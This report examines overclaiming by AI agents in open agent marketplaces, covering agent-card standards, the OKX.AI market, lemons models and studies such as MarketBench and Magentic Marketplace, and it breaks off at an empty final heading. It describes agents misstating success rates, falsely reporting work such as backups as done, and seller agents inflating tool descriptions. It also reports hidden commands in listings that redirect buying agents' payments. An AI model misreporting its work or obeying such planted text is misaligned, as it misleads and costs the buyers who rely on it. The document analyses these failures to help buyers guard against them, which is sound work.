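# Overclaiming by AI agents in open markets for delegated tasks: how it wins work and how buyers can guard against it

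## What an open agent market is and what counts as overclaiming

An open agent market is a marketplace where any operator may list an AI agent and any person or agent may hire it. An AI agent here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and uses other software to do so. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent, collects its earnings and bears its losses. The buyer posts a task and pays for it.

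A buyer sees an agent's price and description, but not how often the agent succeeds at tasks like the buyer's or how much care it takes. An agent that overstates either can therefore win work that would have gone to an agent that describes itself accurately. Overclaiming means stating a higher chance of success, a lower cost or greater care than is true, whether deliberately or by mistake.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) distinguish agent economies by whether they were designed or grew unplanned, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. They think the present course leads to a vast, unplanned agent economy that connects very freely to the human one. This connection is why overclaiming matters even to people who never hire an agent, such as the customers of a shop whose agent botches a job.

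### From posting to payment

Suppose a small online shop wants to move 40,000 customer records from an old database to a new one by Friday, without losing any. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

The shop announces the job by posting the task, the deadline and its conditions, such as making a backup before changing anything. Agents then bid, each giving a price and some account of why it will do the job well. The shop uses an award rule to choose a winner based on the bids and claims. The rule might favor the lowest price, or the best mix of price and reviews. The winning agent does the work, mostly out of the shop's sight, and may hire other agents for parts of it. The shop then checks the work by counting the records and opening a few dozen. Finally, at settlement, the shop pays or disputes the result.

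Real markets often combine or shorten these stages. In a catalogue with fixed prices, the buyer makes a single choice instead of announcing a task, collecting bids and awarding the work. When a service charges a fraction of a cent per request, little checking is practical.

The shop has to award the job when it knows least. Checking the work helps only partly, because the shop can count the records to see whether any are missing but can't tell from the count whether the agent made the backup.

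The pattern is much older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to share out the parts of a problem. A computer with a task to hand out (a "manager") broadcasts an announcement that briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Each idle computer ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids, awards the contract and later receives a report from the contractor. The contractor may also split its task further and become a manager itself.

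Smith's worked example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. A computer acting as manager, with no sensors of its own, requests bids from computers in its area that have them. Each computer checks for itself whether it meets the eligibility conditions, and each bid gives the bidder's position and the name and type of every sensor it has. The manager chooses among the bidders based on these descriptions, without verifying them.

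That was reasonable in Smith's setting. The computers were cooperating on one problem and earned nothing by winning, so none had a reason to list a sensor it lacked. Smith planned for innocent failures, such as late bids, busy machines or conditions so strict that nobody qualified, and included a reply that let a computer report that it was ineligible. An open agent market uses much the same sequence of messages, but the bidders belong to strangers and earn money by winning instead of cooperating on a shared problem.

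### What agents publish about themselves

Two technical standards largely determine what a buyer's software can read about an agent before hiring it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, governs how one agent delegates a task to another. According to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026 and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. Version 1.0 still appears to be the version in use, because MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list it as the supported version in a 2 November release.

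Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that other software can fetch from a fixed path on the operator's website. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card holds the agent's name, description, provider and version, the addresses and connection methods, the security requirements, the kinds of input and output the agent handles, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description, keywords and, optionally, sample requests. The card's "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream its output.

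The card has no field for a success probability, meaning the chance that an agent completes a given task to the agreed standard. The closest thing is the definition of skills as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at". Ghumare describes the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because other agents read the skills list when they decide where to send work. An operator may also sign the card cryptographically, which lets a reader confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true.

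The card matters so much because A2A gives the buyer little other information. As Ghumare explains, the buyer gets the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, such as "working", "failed" or "completed", but not the agent's model, tools, memory or plan. The hired agent reports those states itself, so "completed" is another claim for the buyer to check.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects a model to individual tools, such as a database search or a weather service. It is relevant here because some sellers in agent markets offer a single tool call instead of a whole job. The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lists what a tool definition contains: a name, a description, an input format, and optionally a display title, icons, an output format and annotations. Again, the list does not include a success rate.

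The annotations come closest to a statement about care. They let a tool's provider mark it as read-only or as making no destructive changes. Software that uses the tool must treat these marks as untrusted unless it already trusts the provider. A provider can mark a tool read-only and delete your files anyway, as a blog post from March points out (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the same post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the design how anyone would use a flag they knew they couldn't trust. The same question applies to everything an operator writes on an agent card.

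An operator could add a success rate to either format, since A2A allows extensions to the card and MCP allows custom metadata. But ordinary software skips custom metadata it doesn't recognise, and the operator would still be reporting its own number. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for giving agents identities on a blockchain, notes that MCP and A2A don't inherently cover how to find agents and decide which to trust. It proposes shared public registries to do this.

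### A live market: OKX.AI

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened such a market in beta on 30 June 2026. Operators can list agents there with services and prices, and people or agents can post tasks, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* (Castro, 2026) reports that agents bid on these tasks and that 50 early providers took part in a closed test before the launch. OKX is aiming at crypto developers and people who run a business alone, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

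OKX (2026) divides a task into stages that closely match the shop's job: publication, negotiation, delivery, acceptance and, if needed, a dispute, which other agents vote on as evaluators. Buyers pay immediately for standardised calls. For larger jobs, the design uses escrow, so neither party can access the money until the work is accepted. The Block quotes the announcement as though escrow was working at launch, but Castro wrote that escrow and dispute resolution were "coming soon".

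Providers on the platform list each service with a name, description, type and fee. Buyers can also read ratings and reviews, and look up the top providers by sales. Outsiders have begun to build on these records. For example, Quorix, a service on the platform, offers buyers a "reputation audit" based on an agent's rating, sales and reviews.

All of this goes beyond what an agent card contains and comes from actual transactions, but it is not a success rate. A sales figure shows how often people hired an agent, but the shop wants to know what share of database jobs ended with every record in place. The platform's other precautions don't supply that information either. Castro reports that the security firm CertiK checks wallets and tokens, which covers the payment side. OKX also instructs the software that displays listings to treat their text as untrusted and ignore anything in it that reads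 like a command. That protects a buyer's agent from hijacking, but it doesn't verify a claim such as "expert in database migration."

These markets are young, and their rules may change quickly. Castro recalls that Virtuals Protocol, which built one of the first agent marketplaces in crypto, attracted a lot of enthusiasm in January 2025, but usage then declined and its token lost about 86% of its price.

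### What a buyer may be misled about

The most obvious subject of overclaiming is ability. Suppose an agent bidding for the shop's job states a 95% chance of moving every record intact, but would succeed in only 70 of 100 such jobs. Its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities of success match its actual success rates, is poor. The shop can't establish that from one job, because an agent that truthfully states 95% also fails one time in twenty, and either agent's failure would look the same to the shop. Overclaiming is even harder to establish when an agent describes its ability only with adjectives, because the shop has no number to compare with the agent's results.

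A lowball bid is one below the expected cost of doing the task as promised, such as when the agent bids $40 for work that will cost its operator $70. It isn't always deceptive, since an operator may knowingly take a loss to earn its first reviews. It becomes overclaiming when the operator falsely presents $40 as enough to cover the job. The shop may find out on Thursday night, when the agent stops halfway and asks for more money.

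A listing may also name a leading model while the operator secretly sends the work to a cheaper one. Buyers judge ability by the model's name, so a false name makes them overestimate the chance of success. The switch can do harm even when the records arrive safely, for example if the cheaper model is run by a company that the shop would never have given its customers' addresses to.

Care is the hardest of the four to see. The shop asked for a backup, and it would also like the agent to rehearse on a copy and keep customer data away from outside services. If the agent skips all of this and nothing goes wrong, the finished database looks the same as it would after careful work. A lack of ability usually shows in the result, but a lack of care may go unnoticed for years until something goes wrong, so agents are tempted to save money by skipping safety work.

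### Lies and honest errors

The same false statement can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The operator may be lying. It writes the listing, chooses the model and keeps the earnings, so it has the means and the motive. An operator that advertises a 95% success rate after seeing 70% in its own tests is an ordinary dishonest seller, and the usual remedies apply, such as penalties and exclusion.

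The model may also be lying, even against its operator's wishes. "Lying" is a disputed word for what a language model does, but a buyer can check whether the agent had information that contradicted its statement. For example, the agent may report that it made a backup when its own log contains no such step. The operator may have asked for strictly accurate reports and be as deceived as the shop. Fining the operator gives it a reason to look into the problem, but fixing it requires changing the model's training or instructions, or having the log checked independently.

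An overclaim can also be an honest mistake. The operator may have tested the agent on small, tidy databases and expected the result to carry over to the shop's messy one, or the model's estimate of the job's difficulty may be wrong. Threats do little to correct an estimate made in good faith. Better measurement can correct it, and so can a buyer who learns to discount that agent's figures. But measurement alone won't stop an operator that knows the true figure from overstating it.

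Buyers can rarely tell what caused an overclaim, and the causes can overlap. If an operator suspects its agent's figures are too favorable and deliberately avoids testing them, its conduct falls somewhere between error and fraud.

### Four terms from economics

Economists have studied sellers who know more than their buyers for decades, and four of their terms recur throughout this subject.

Adverse selection is the tendency for worse sellers to enter a market, or be chosen in it, when buyers can't observe quality. The classic account is George Akerlof's "lemons" model of used cars. If the shop can't tell a careful $70 agent from a careless $40 one, it hires the $40 one, and after losing enough jobs this way, the careful operator leaves the market.

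Moral hazard is a seller's temptation to take less care when the buyer cannot see the care taken. For example, an agent that is able to make the backup skips it after winning the job because the shop will check only the finished database. A market can suffer from both moral hazard and adverse selection, because adverse selection affects who wins the job, not what the winner does afterwards.

Limited liability is a cap on what a seller can lose, set by its assets or by law. An operator whose company holds $500 loses at most $500 when its agent destroys records worth $20,000, and the shop bears the rest.

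An incomplete contract doesn't say what happens in some circumstances that later arise. For example, the shop's post doesn't mention duplicate records, and on Thursday the agent finds 3,000 of them and asks for another $50 to sort them out. Economists use the term "renegotiation" for reopening the price or terms after the award. The shop is in a poor position to refuse because the deadline is a day away and the other bidders are gone.

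## Checking whether an award rule rewards overclaiming

A buyer can check an award rule before using it by making up two bidders and working out which one wins. Suppose the shop posts a small job that is worth $100 to it if done successfully and nothing otherwise. A careful agent succeeds 90% of the time, costs its operator $20 to run and asks for $25. A cheap agent succeeds 55% of the time, costs $5 to run and asks for $15. Both claim a 90% chance of success, but only the careful agent's claim is true.

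### Flat fees

Suppose the shop pays a flat fee whether or not the work succeeds, and gives the job to the agent with the highest claimed value minus price. The claimed value is the agent's stated success probability times $100.

| | Careful agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed success probability | 90% | 90% |
| True success probability | 90% | 55% |
| Price | $25 | $15 |
| Claimed value minus price | $65 | $75 |
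| True value minus price | $65 | $40 |
| Operator's profit | $5 | $10 |

The cheap agent wins by $75 to $65. On average the shop then gets $40 from the job, $25 less than the $65 it would have got from the careful agent. Of that $25, $5 goes to the cheap agent's operator as extra profit. The other $20 goes to no one, because the cheap agent produces $50 of value after running costs and the careful agent produces $70.

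The cheap agent wins this award only because it overclaims. With an accurate claim of 55%, it would score $40 and lose. It needs to claim more than 80% to win, and under a flat fee its operator loses no money for a false claim when the work fails.

If the shop ignores the claims and takes the lowest price, the cheap agent wins at $15 without lying. An award rule can therefore lead to a bad choice even when every claim is true.

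### Payment only on success

The obvious fix is to pay nothing for failed work. Each agent then has to charge enough on its successes to cover its failures. Its break-even bid, the lowest price at which it expects to lose nothing by winning, is its running cost divided by its true success probability:

- careful agent: $20 ÷ 0.90 = $22.22
- cheap agent: $5 ÷ 0.55 = $9.09

If competition pushes both agents down to these prices and the lowest price wins, the cheap agent still gets the job. The shop receives $100 minus $9.09 in 55% of cases, which averages $50. The careful agent would still have been the better hire, because the shop would have received $100 minus $22.22 in 90% of cases, an average of $70. The shop does better with $50 than with the $40 from the flat fee, but only because break-even bids leave the operator no profit.

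When the job fails, the operator loses its $9.09 fee and the shop loses the $100 it hoped for, but the operator's bid reflects only the lost fee. Using the bidders' claims again doesn't help either. If the shop subtracts each bidder's price from $100 and multiplies the result by the claimed probability of success, the cheap agent's false claim of 90% gives it a score of about $82, against $70 for the careful agent.

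The cheap agent is sometimes the right choice, though. The careful agent costs $15 more to run and succeeds 35 percentage points more often, so the shop should prefer it only if success is worth more than about $43. For a job worth $30, the shop should prefer the cheap agent.

The same arithmetic works for any award rule. The buyer first works out who would win if every bidder told the truth, and whether that agent would produce the most value. The buyer then raises the weaker agent's claim and checks whether the winner changes, and whether the operator pays anything for the false claim when the work fails. If the higher claim wins the job and the operator pays nothing for it, the rule rewards overclaiming. The buyer won't know the real success rates, so it makes sense to try several plausible pairs.

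### Akerlof's lemons

So far the shop has believed the claims it reads. Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars shows how a market can fail even when buyers are not fooled.

Imagine three used cars, worth $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000 to their owners. Buyers value each car at 20% more than its owner does, so all three should sell. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they'll pay at most the average value to them, which is $4,800. The owner of the best car won't sell at that price and withdraws. Buyers expect this, so they'll pay at most $3,600, the average value to them of the two remaining cars. That is too little for the owner of the $4,000 car, so only the worst car sells.

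A sceptical shop has a similar problem. Suppose half of all agents are careful and half are cheap, and the shop has learned to treat every claim of "90%" as the average, 72.5%. Under the flat-fee rule, the careful agent now scores $47.50 and the cheap agent $57.50. The cheap agent wins by the same $10 as before, because the shop lowers both claims equally and the scores differ only by price. To choose correctly, the shop needs evidence about each agent so that it can lower the cheap agent's claim more than the careful agent's.

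The comparison with cars is inexact because the shop would pay up to $72.50 for an average agent, which easily covers the careful agent's $20 running cost. Price competition drives the careful operator out instead, once cheap agents push the fee below $20.

### When claims can separate good agents from bad

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) turns Akerlof's argument into a model of agents that advertise to each other. Each provider knows whether its own reliability is high or low. It publishes an advertisement, and callers form a belief about its reliability. The more reliable they think it is, the more work or money it gets. A low-reliability provider gains g by passing as a high-reliability one.

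The first theorem covers advertisements that are free and that nobody verifies. If callers trusted one message more than another, any provider sending the less trusted message would switch to the more trusted one. The difference in trust therefore can't last, and callers end up treating every provider as average. Economists call this pooling, and they call it separation when callers can tell the types of provider apart.

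Nobody therefore invests in quality, because a provider that pays to become reliable looks the same as one that doesn't and gets nothing back. In the running example, an operator that wins jobs at $25 makes $5 on each with the careful agent, but $20 if it switches to the cheap setup and keeps the same listing. Reliable providers may also leave the market, but Mittal shows that they do so only if the average provider earns less than they could make elsewhere.

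The second theorem adds a credential, such as a pass in a test, that is harder for a low-reliability provider to get. The credential costs a high-reliability provider c_H and a low-reliability provider c_H + c. Separation is possible if and only if

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H.

The first condition makes the credential worth getting for a reliable provider, and the second makes it unprofitable for an unreliable provider to fake, because the total cost of faking, c_H + c, is more than the gain, g. If the credential costs a reliable provider nothing, the second condition reduces to c > g.

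For example, suppose buyers pay agents their full expected value. An agent that buyers believe succeeds 90% of the time earns $90, and one they believe succeeds 55% of the time earns $55, so g is $35. If the credential costs the careful agent $10 per job, it must cost the cheap agent more than $35.

A credential can also be too expensive for reliable providers. According to a corollary, a provider will pay to become reliable only if doing so costs at most g − c_H. Being careful costs $15 per job in the example, so the credential can cost the careful agent at most $20. At $25, buyers could still use it to tell the two agents apart, but no operator would have a reason to build a careful agent.

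Meeting the conditions makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model also has pooling outcomes in which buyers hold pessimistic beliefs. Mittal rules these out with a standard assumption about how buyers interpret an unexpected credential.

The model also partly conflicts with the paper's account of overclaiming. Providers in the model know their own reliability, but Mittal attributes the typical wrong answer to agents that make "faithful reports of mistaken beliefs". The cost of faking a credential won't deter an operator that is honestly mistaken, although a test may still expose its agent.

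Mittal illustrates the theorems with a simulation. Each provider decides whether to invest in reliability and what to advertise, then revises its choices over many rounds. Low-reliability providers succeed with probability 0.55 and high-reliability ones with probability 0.92. Half the providers start out reliable. When callers believe advertisements without evidence, nearly all providers stop investing within a few rounds and reliability falls to 0.55. When faking costs 1.5 times what it gains, 58% of providers invest and callers get reliability close to 0.92. The change happens abruptly where the cost of faking equals the gain.

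These numbers all follow from assumptions. Mittal chose the two reliabilities, and the simulation contains no language models. Its results match the theorems' predictions, but they can't show how unreliable real agents are or how quickly a real market would decline.

### Where the lemons argument weakens

The argument is much weaker when results are easy to check. Suppose the shop can tell at once whether the job succeeded, a failure does no damage and there is time to try again. If the shop pays only on success, it can keep hiring cheap agents until one succeeds, which leaves it with $100 minus $9.09, or about $91. Careful agents would leave it with about $78. The shop can then choose the right agent by taking the lowest price, and the false 90% hardly matters. But this depends on the attempts being independent. If the cheap agent fails because the job is beyond it, hiring it again only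 wastes time. The reasoning also doesn't apply to the database move, where a failed attempt could destroy the records.

Sellers that come back for more work have more to lose from a false claim. Mittal estimates the future earnings at stake as roughly g × p × δ/(1 − δ), where g is the gain from the overclaim, p is the chance in each period that buyers catch it, and δ is how much the operator values the next period's earnings relative to this one's. With δ at 0.9 and a one-in-five chance of detection, the operator stands to lose 1.8 times what it gains, so honesty is more profitable. With δ at 0.5 and the same chance of detection, it stands to lose only a fifth of the gain. An operator that can relist its agent under a new name also has little to lose.

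Akerlof's argument relies on people walking away from bad deals, which AI agents may not do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services, such as repairs, where the customer can't easily judge what work was necessary. Compared with people in earlier experiments, more of the AI agents took part, often nearly all of them, but trade was concentrated on fewer sellers. Some customer agents kept going to the experts even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. Some expert agents told to care about overall efficiency kept working at a loss.

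This suggests that a market of AI agents might stay busy while buyers lose money, rather than shrink the way a used-car market does. That seems worse in one respect, because a fall in trade would at least alert the platform to the problem.

### Whether buying agents discount claims

If buying agents were good at spotting empty claims, overclaiming would bring in little work. The evidence on this is mixed.

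In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a request and two tools that could handle it. The tools were identical except for edits to one description. The researchers ran every case with the tools in both orders, because models tend to favor whichever comes first.

One edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and saying that it should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was similar. Calling the tool the most effective, without suggesting when to use it, still gave a ratio of 4.4 to one with GPT-4.1. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about 12 to one.

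Specific claims had less effect. Saying that more than 100,000 users trusted the tool gave it only about 1.3 times the usage with GPT-4.1 and made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning didn't seem to protect models from assertive descriptions. Across all its matchups, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the assertively described tools 17 times as often as their competitors, the largest effect among the ten models.

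These ratios show how easily a description can sway a model's choice between equally good tools. The models had no prices, ratings or past results to go on, and they lost nothing by choosing the edited tool because it worked just as well. The experiment doesn't show that a confident sentence would outweigh a known difference in quality.

The researchers wrote those edits themselves, but seller agents may come up with their own. *Toolflation* (2026) reports that seller agents spontaneously distort tool markets by optimising their descriptions for AI buyers. It covers 20 markets, each with ten sellers running the same model. The buyer was either Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 or Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI judges counted the unsupported claims in each description. If sellers do this unprompted, an operator could end up with an overclaiming listing without asking for one.

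*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, found more resistance to manipulation in a more complete simulated market. Customers' agents in the simulation search for restaurants or contractors, message them and pay. The researchers planted manipulative text in some businesses' descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden commands to the buying agent.

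Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strongly worded hidden command had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Hidden commands often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked on the two open models.

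A single boastful sentence swayed GPT-4.1 in one study, while fake awards had little effect on it in the other, so the model alone can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that customers in the simulated market wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, and the agent could ask about all of these. A fake award had no bearing on whether a restaurant had outdoor seating. In the tool experiment, the model had only the description to go on. If this is right, buying agents discount claims when they have better evidence, and they would be easier to mislead in a market where the main evidence is an agent card. A false success probability may also be harder to discount than a fake award, because it bears directly on what the buyer wants to know.

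Even the resistant models favored the first offer they received. When several businesses sent offers, Bansal and colleagues found that the first to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third won almost nothing in most cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. The shop may write an award rule that weighs price against quality, but if its agent accepts the first reasonable offer, the job goes to whichever agent replies fastest. This favors agents that bid before working out whether they can do the job. A platform can prevent this by holding all bids until a deadline and then showing them to the buyer together in random order.

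The market in this study ran on invented data, and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases. The models in both studies are also more than a year old, so current models may do better or worse.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people will complain or leave poor reviews when their buying agents fail to spot bad sellers, though it tested differences in negotiating ability and involved no false claims.

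The company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then negotiated for them in four versions of the same market, with no human involvement once trading began. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged real goods only for the 186 deals made in one of the all-Opus versions.

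The stronger model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four versions, without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but with so few people, the study could also have missed a real preference.

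A few dollars on a secondhand item is easy to overlook, but the shop would certainly notice if its customer records disappeared. The finding is more relevant to mediocre work that doesn't obviously fail, where the buyer has no better version to compare it with. Satisfied reviews of such work may be weak evidence that the agent was any good.

In a more controlled follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had employees in six offices trade books through Claude agents. Each person chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent captured its owner's taste. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

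When Anthropic reran the book markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This makes the false model names described earlier more serious, because careful prompting may not make up the difference if an operator secretly swaps in a weaker model. Project Deal suggests that the customer may not notice the swap.

### The lack of field data

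As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published field data on whether agents that overclaim win more work in a live, open market. Project Deal comes closest because people exchanged real belongings, but they were colleagues, Anthropic supplied all the agents, and nobody chose an agent based on its claims.

OKX.AI and similar platforms already hold some of the data a study would need, such as sales and ratings. Researchers would also need the claims each agent made when it bid, an independent check of the finished work, and the losing bids. Without the losing bids, they couldn't tell whether a better agent had been available.

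## Measuring how well agents judge their own ability

A penalty for false claims is useful only if agents can make true ones. So even a buyer with a sound award rule needs to know how accurately the agents judge their own ability.

### Why bidding depends on self-knowledge

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, give an argument for letting agents bid. A buyer can hire a strong, expensive agent or a weak, cheap one. Each agent suits some tasks better than others, partly by chance, and the buyer can't see which. Without bidding, the buyer can always hire the strong agent, always hire the weak one, or run both and use whichever result works. If the agents bid, the buyer takes the lowest bid and pays only if the work succeeds.

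Bidding does at least as well as any of these fixed rules if each agent knows which tasks it can do (their Proposition 1). Bidding does strictly better if the fixed rule would sometimes pick the wrong agent, pay two agents when one was enough, or pay for an attempt that was bound to fail.

The careful and cheap agents from the $100 job show how this works. They cost $20 and $5 to run and succeed 90% and 55% of the time. If their successes are independent, there are four cases:

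| Who can do the task | How often | Who wins | Value minus running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.5% | Cheap agent | $95 |
| Only the careful agent | 40.5% | Careful agent | $80 |
| Only the cheap agent | 5.5% | Cheap agent | $95 |
| Neither | 4.5% | No one | $0 |

Bidding produces an average of $84.65. Always hiring the careful agent produces $70, always hiring the cheap one $50, and running both $70.50.

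The proof compares the two rules case by case. Compared with always hiring the careful agent, bidding saves the buyer $15 when both agents can do the task and $20 when neither can. When only the cheap agent can do it, bidding gains the buyer $115, because the buyer gets $95 of value instead of wasting $20. The rules tie when only the careful agent can do it.

The proof relies on each agent knowing, when it sets its bid, whether its probability of success at the task is 1 or 0. An agent that is certain to succeed has a break-even bid equal to its running cost, while one that is certain to fail stays out because no price would cover its cost.

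Suppose instead that each agent knows only its average success rate. The break-even bids are then $9.09 and $22.22 on every task, as before, and the cheap agent always wins. The average falls from $84.65 to $50, which is $20 less than the buyer would get by always hiring the careful agent without an auction. A cheap agent that believes it can do everything causes the same loss, because it bids $5 even on tasks it will fail.

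Fradkin and Krishnan accept that a real market doesn't need agents to know their own ability perfectly. Bidding can help as long as an agent's estimate gives the buyer new information.

### What happened when models forecast their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan tested how well current agents judge their own ability, using 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each report and the commands for checking a fix, then had to "estimate the probability that you could complete this task correctly in one attempt". They also estimated how many tokens the attempt would use. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and operators usually pay for them.

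The researchers turned each pair of estimates into a break-even bid:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) ÷ p

Here p is the stated success probability and $2 is the penalty for failing. For each bid, a computer then drew a reserve price, the most the buyer would pay, at random between $0 and $1. A bid below the reserve won at the reserve price rather than the bid price. An agent therefore had nothing to gain by bidding above or below its true break-even price.

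| Model | Average stated success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 |
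| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 |

The first three models were equally able, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions as GPT-5.2. The formula explains most of this difference. Ignoring token costs, a stated 92.9% gives a bid of 15 cents, which beats about 85% of the possible reserve prices. A stated 63.2% gives a bid of $1.16, which can't win, because an agent has to state more than two-thirds to have any chance. GPT-5.2 understated its ability so much that it had no chance in most auctions. A model that stated its true 80.6% every time would bid 48 cents and win about half of them.

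Errors about cost also affected the bids. Gemini used 31 times as many tokens as it estimated, while Opus used 2.4 times as many, so Gemini's bids were too low for two reasons. (Fradkin and Krishnan give two different overall medians for the token estimates, 2% and 19% of actual use, so the figures for each model are a safer guide.)

Each auction had only one bidder, so Gemini's 84.6% win rate was against a random number rather than the other five models.

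Gemini, the most overconfident model, also had the largest reported profit, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty, so the win rates are better evidence than the profits. Gemini failed 19.4% of its tasks. If it won those as often as the rest, its penalties would come to about 33 cents per task. Its successes could have earned at most about 40 cents per task, which would leave a profit of roughly 7 cents, not the reported 30.

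The actual success rates also depended on the tools. They came from runs in which the models could execute tests and revise their work. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of a 50-task subset (74%) that way. When each attempt was a single patch with no testing, it solved 24 of the same 50 (48%), even with a second try. Its average forecast of 63% looks too low for the first setup and would be too high for the second. The forecasting prompt apparently didn't describe the tools, which may explain some of the error.

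### Scoring a set of forecasts

Comparing the average forecast with the success rate doesn't show whether an agent can tell easy jobs from hard ones, an ability called discrimination. An agent that states 80% for every job and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the shop tell which jobs are harder. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

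The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. For each job, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the job succeeded or 0 if it failed, and square the result. The score is the average over all jobs, and lower is better. If the true probability is q and the agent states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The agent's claim doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. If the cheap agent honestly reports 55%, its expected score is 0.2475. Claiming 90% raises the expected score to 0.37, an increase equal to the square of the 35-point exaggeration. A score that rewards honest forecasts in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

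A buyer can judge an agent's Brier score by comparing it with the score from forecasting the agent's average success rate for every task. Brier skill is the percentage improvement over that simple forecast. In MarketBench, only the two Claude models improved on it, by 6% and 2%, while GPT-5-mini's score was 30.5% worse. For the other four of the six models, a buyer who knew the average success rate would have done better to ignore the individual forecasts. These figures are imprecise because each model failed only about 20 tasks.

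### Giving agents their own track record

A simple remedy is to tell the agent how it has done before. Fradkin and Krishnan added a short card to the prompt with the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated probability of success and how much it usually underestimated its token use. Where there was enough data, the card also gave the model's record on the same software project. The card for Opus 4.5 showed that it had passed 81.5% of 92 other tasks after stating an average probability of 76.6%.

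Across the six models, the average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, while the actual pass rate was 79.0%. The average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169, but overall skill was still slightly negative, and average auction profit fell from 8.5 cents to 8.2 cents. The card corrected the general level of the forecasts but gave the models little information about which tasks they would fail.

The researchers also had the six models compete for the 50-task subset in the plainer setup, with bids scored on price and stated success probability. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 alone. They then replaced the bidding with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the tasks and assigned the workers. Workers assigned this way solved 27 tasks, while a new run of the market solved 23.

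The router's four-task lead over the market is weak evidence for central planning, because two nominally identical market runs differed by six tasks. A version of the market that gave bidders their own records solved 28 tasks, which is also within the noise.

Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the drop from 29 to 23 to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more of the work and did it badly. Here, unlike in the single-bidder auctions, an overconfident agent took jobs from better ones, although this result comes from one small run.

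### How picking a winner favors honest mistakes

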